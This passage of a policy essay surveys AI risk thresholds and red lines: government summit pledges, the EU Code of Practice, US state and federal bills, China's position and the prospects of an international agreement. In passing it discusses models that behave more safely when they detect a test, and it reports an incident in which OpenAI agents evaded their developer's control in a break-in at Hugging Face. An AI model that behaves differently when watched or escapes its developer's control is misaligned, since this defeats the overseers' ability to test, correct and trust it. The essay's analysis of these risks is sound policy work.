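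A better threshold would probably measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it classifies its situation as a test. Suppose one model identifies its situation correctly 95% of the time and refuses 99% of dangerous requests both in tests and in real use. A second model identifies its situation correctly only 58% of the time, but refuses 99% in tests and 80% in real use. The Berkeley rule would stop the first model, which behaves consistently, and allow the second.

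Evaluators would need realistic tests or careful study of real traffic to measure that difference, and nobody has settled how large it may be. Until then, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends keeping the test results but narrowing the claims developers base on them. For example, a company might say its model refused dangerous requests under specified test conditions, without claiming that it will refuse them after release.

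## What governments have adopted

Governments first promised to set risk thresholds of their own on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China took part in the discussions, according to the UK government, but did not sign the statement.

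The ministers gave two examples of dangerous capabilities. One is meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or replicating without explicit human approval.

Both examples are narrower than the red lines the scientists proposed in Beijing two months earlier. A model that helped a government build a secret biological weapon would fall outside the first example, although the ministers reaffirmed the treaties that ban such weapons. The ministers mentioned only human approval for replication, while the Beijing signatories also wanted human assistance.

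The pledge also left out part of a complete threshold. The ministers intended to identify when a model without safeguards becomes dangerous, but did not promise to decide how much protection would then be enough.

### Paris and New Delhi

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged governments to agree on the need for international thresholds, as they have in aviation and civil nuclear power. France instead focused the meeting, which it had renamed the AI Action Summit, on investment and innovation. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concluded that the organisers were supposed to build on the Seoul promises but had ignored them entirely.

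Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the Paris summit, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that companies' safety frameworks were discussed in hotels around the city, in sessions that participating organisations had hastily arranged. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and the UK refused to sign the final statement, probably for different reasons. The UK complained that it did not address the harder questions of national security, while many observers thought the Americans objected to its language on diversity.

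At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, both countries signed, as did China. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts the total at about 90 countries and international organisations, roughly three times as many as in Seoul. But the declaration contained much less. It did not mention frontier AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. A draft reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security, and its main new project in that area is a voluntary library of tools and benchmarks.

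The companies also promised less in New Delhi, where they agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. IAPS found that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. The 27 countries do not appear to have produced the shared thresholds their ministers promised there either.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Legislators have gone further than diplomats, though mostly by requiring developers to set limits. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of these providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers thresholds.

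A developer that follows the Code first defines tiers for each systemic risk. It must state the tiers in terms of what a model can do, though it may add estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. For some risks a developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four that the Code always requires it to assess:

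- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to reveal its full abilities and safeguards that people might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become unacceptable soon, the developer must fix the problem before continuing to develop, sell or use the model.

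This is close to what Raman and colleagues recommend, except that the developer chooses the size of the margin. Suppose two companies both consider a 30-point gain in novices' test scores unacceptable, and both measure a gain of 22 points. If one has a margin of 5 points and the other a margin of 10, the first may release its model but the second may not. Both comply with the Code if they can justify their margins.

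The Code gives no figure for deaths or damage, and its most specific numbers concern the theft of model weights. A developer's security must account for outside groups without state backing, which the Code defines as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A developer is exempt from the security rules if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. This makes sense, since a thief could get better weights for free, but the exemption is a marginal baseline of the kind that worries the Berkeley team.

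Another rule in the Code is better guarded against risk creep. A developer can do less work on a new model if it is about as safe as a "safe reference model", which must have had the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. A developer therefore can't easily approve a long series of slightly stronger models by comparing each one with the last.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to challenge a developer's judgement and make the final decision itself. It can demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards, fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. However, the Commission prefers to start with private technical discussions, and the developer's risk report goes to the AI Office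 but not necessarily to the public. These arrangements only partly meet the demand for outside verification in the survey by Schuett and colleagues.

The EU also has true red lines, but they apply to particular uses of AI, which are banned whatever safeguards are in place. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists bans on systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or score them unfairly. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit material without consent, followed on 2 December 2026. Legislators probably found these practices easier to prohibit because most people already agree that they are wrong, and a regulator can recognise them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

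### California and New York

The American state laws do put numbers on the harm. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage

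The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally set a higher threshold than California's. It covered "critical harm" of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

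| Law | Training computation | Harm in the definition | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations | No figure | The developer, but the AI Office can intervene |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The state defines the harm and the developer sets the threshold |
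| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |

According to the law firm Davis Polk, both states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk". The legislators defined how severe the harm must be but not how likely. One developer could set its threshold at a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a model killing 60 people, and another could set it at 1 in 100,000. Both would have published a threshold, but the first would tolerate a hundred times as much risk. A court might eventually have to decide which of these risks is "material".

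These figures are far below the UK government's and Karnofsky's, but they match those in OpenAI's governance framework, so the definition may already be turning into a standard.

SB 53 also has a baseline of sorts. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. For example, a chatbot that repeats dangerous information from a chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk under the law.

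The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the size of the harm matters. OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, but nobody died and there is no sign of losses near $1 billion. The incident would count only as evidence that a similar model might one day do much more harm, and the developer would be the first to judge how strong that evidence was.

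Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company follows its own framework, but an audit does not make a lenient threshold stricter.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government more direct control. The proposal furthest along is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and other representatives from both parties introduced in July 2026. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, says the bill holds companies to one standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government would license private organisations to judge whether a company meets it.

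Letting several organisations compete could produce better tests, or it could let companies look for the most lenient examiner. To address the second risk, the bill would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill as introduced would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom, which developed the competing-verifier approach and has an interest in its success, considers that threshold a weakness and wants the government to be able to act earlier. By the time a catastrophe is imminent, a thief may already have the weights, or the developer may have published them.

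Two more proposals had followed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
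| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would most clearly move the release decision from the company to the state, because a developer's own risk assessment would not be enough to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government limit the pace of progress, which matters for AI systems that improve themselves inside a company and never reach the public. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and OpenAI took much less time than that to go from a model that failed every attempt at the Zero Energy test to one that passed every attempt.

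None of these proposals is law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. At that stage, the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, but the current versions of all three proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

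Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a proposal for a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which is closer to a red line. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the government. Almost everyone would want to prevent AI from dominating people, but the cognitive criterion needs a test, since current models already outperform experts in some fields and fail at tasks that many people find easy. Without a test, a company could argue indefinitely that its system was not yet superintelligent.

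### China's official position

Chinese officials have become more explicit about the danger of losing control of AI. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

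The most developed Chinese limits are probably still the voluntary yellow and red lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, because the announcement of future standards and the essay in a party journal don't set thresholds. But the essay makes it harder to argue that China's leadership regards loss of control as a Western preoccupation.

Abroad, China supports global rules in general terms. Its delegation in New Delhi called for deeper cooperation on AI governance, though IAPS found the delegation smaller and quieter than the one in Paris. The delegation's leader, Vice-Minister Chen Jiachang, also praised open-source AI, which could cause conflict in any talks on strict capability limits.

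### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to have an international agreement operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The first signatories included ten Nobel laureates (Wikiwand, *Global call for AI red lines*) and several people who had worked at AI companies such as Anthropic, Baidu, Google DeepMind and xAI (eWeek, *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*).

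The agreement would consist of a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify that countries and companies respect them, and an independent international body to oversee the arrangement. The signatories left the list to governments and offered only examples. These include actions by AI systems, such as replicating autonomously or helping to design a biological weapon, and human uses of AI, such as for social scoring, mass surveillance, impersonation or nuclear warfare.

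Asking for all of these red lines at once brings in more supporters but makes a single agreement harder to reach. A government can stop its own police from using AI for mass surveillance whenever it likes, though many will not want to. The red line on self-replication needs an international agreement much more, because no government can prevent another country's models from replicating. It also needs far better tests than the ban on surveillance.

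The deadline is less than four weeks away, and there is no such agreement. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The meeting's clearest achievement was to widen participation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

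On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants it in place by next year. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this work themselves.

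These elements overlap with the second and third parts of the Global Call, verification and independent oversight. They omit its list of prohibitions, although Guterres separately supports a ban on autonomous weapons that choose whom to kill. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, and the hosts wanted principles that each state could adapt to its own system. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue this more modest plan.

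### Obstacles to an agreement

The most obvious obstacle is the contest between the United States and China, which Știrile ProTV's *Cursa contra cronometru pentru controlul IA* describes as a fierce race for technological supremacy. Each might accept a limit if it could be sure the other would respect it. But to verify a ban on training models able to escape their developer's control, each would have to know what the other's laboratories were building. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack left important questions open. Inspectors from a rival country would need at least as much access, and could learn commercial and military secrets.

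US President Donald Trump opposes strong rules. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slower pace of development. Trump replied that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. He then brought executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. The industry is also split, since the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

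His administration's position on international rules is just as firm. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings sees some room for compromise because the same delegation signed a declaration that refers to voluntary frameworks. That seems right, but the companies already have voluntary frameworks.

Richer and poorer countries also differ about which danger is most urgent. Many governments' greatest fear is being left without access to AI, and Brookings found that the New Delhi summit reflected this. But poorer countries also have a reason to want stricter limits, because they are less able to cope if something goes wrong. Mediafax reports UN figures of about 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

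UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African and Caribbean Creole ones. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could judge the residual risk acceptable and release a model that gives dangerous answers in Haitian Creole.

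Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She agreed, when asked about an AI agent that hacks a Barbadian bank, that the AI lab should pay and that her government should be able to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. Barbados could pass such a law without waiting for the United States or China, but a company might find it easier to leave a small market than to comply.

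### The case for a narrow agreement

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks governments should stop trying to handle every AI issue at one summit. He would deal with the security risks of the most advanced models through smaller, more technical channels, separately from inclusion and economic growth. An agreement on these risks would need American support, which he expects to be easier to win if the rules affect only a few developers.

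His best argument is that China, the United States and the UK share an enemy in criminal groups. All three have far more computer systems to protect than any such group does, so none of them gains from models that let these groups attack infrastructure or commit large-scale fraud. They could cooperate on preventing this while competing elsewhere, perhaps starting with advice on how to make models hard to misuse. Countries on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could help them reach a common view of the risks.

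The Seoul ministers' wording on weapons fits this approach. It covers only help to non-state actors, so no government has to give up anything for its own forces. It is also easier to verify than a limit on training. A terrorist group needs a model that it can buy, download or steal, and foreign experts can test models that are sold or downloadable without entering a laboratory. They could not check as easily whether a company's weights were safe from theft.

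Even a narrow agreement would hurt some countries more than others. If it banned publishing the weights of any model that gives terrorists substantial help, companies that sell access to closed models could continue with better safeguards, while companies that publish their weights would have to withhold their best models. China, whose officials promote open source, might see that as a rule written to favor its competitors. A fair agreement would probably have to give poorer countries another way to use the restricted models, since those countries benefit most from free models.

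Ó hÉigeartaigh also suggested in 2025 that a major security incident might make governments take the risks more seriously. The Hugging Face attack partly tested this. It prompted several of the bills in Congress, but the president dismissed the wider danger as a hoax two months later, and the Bridgetown summit still ended with a request for talks.

Some governments may go ahead without the two largest powers. In a video message to Bridgetown, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, much as the scientists had proposed in Beijing. A group that included the EU could put pressure on AI companies to accept, because few would want to give up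 the European market. Its members would first have to turn the principles into testable limits, work the Seoul ministers had hoped to finish before the last summit in Paris.
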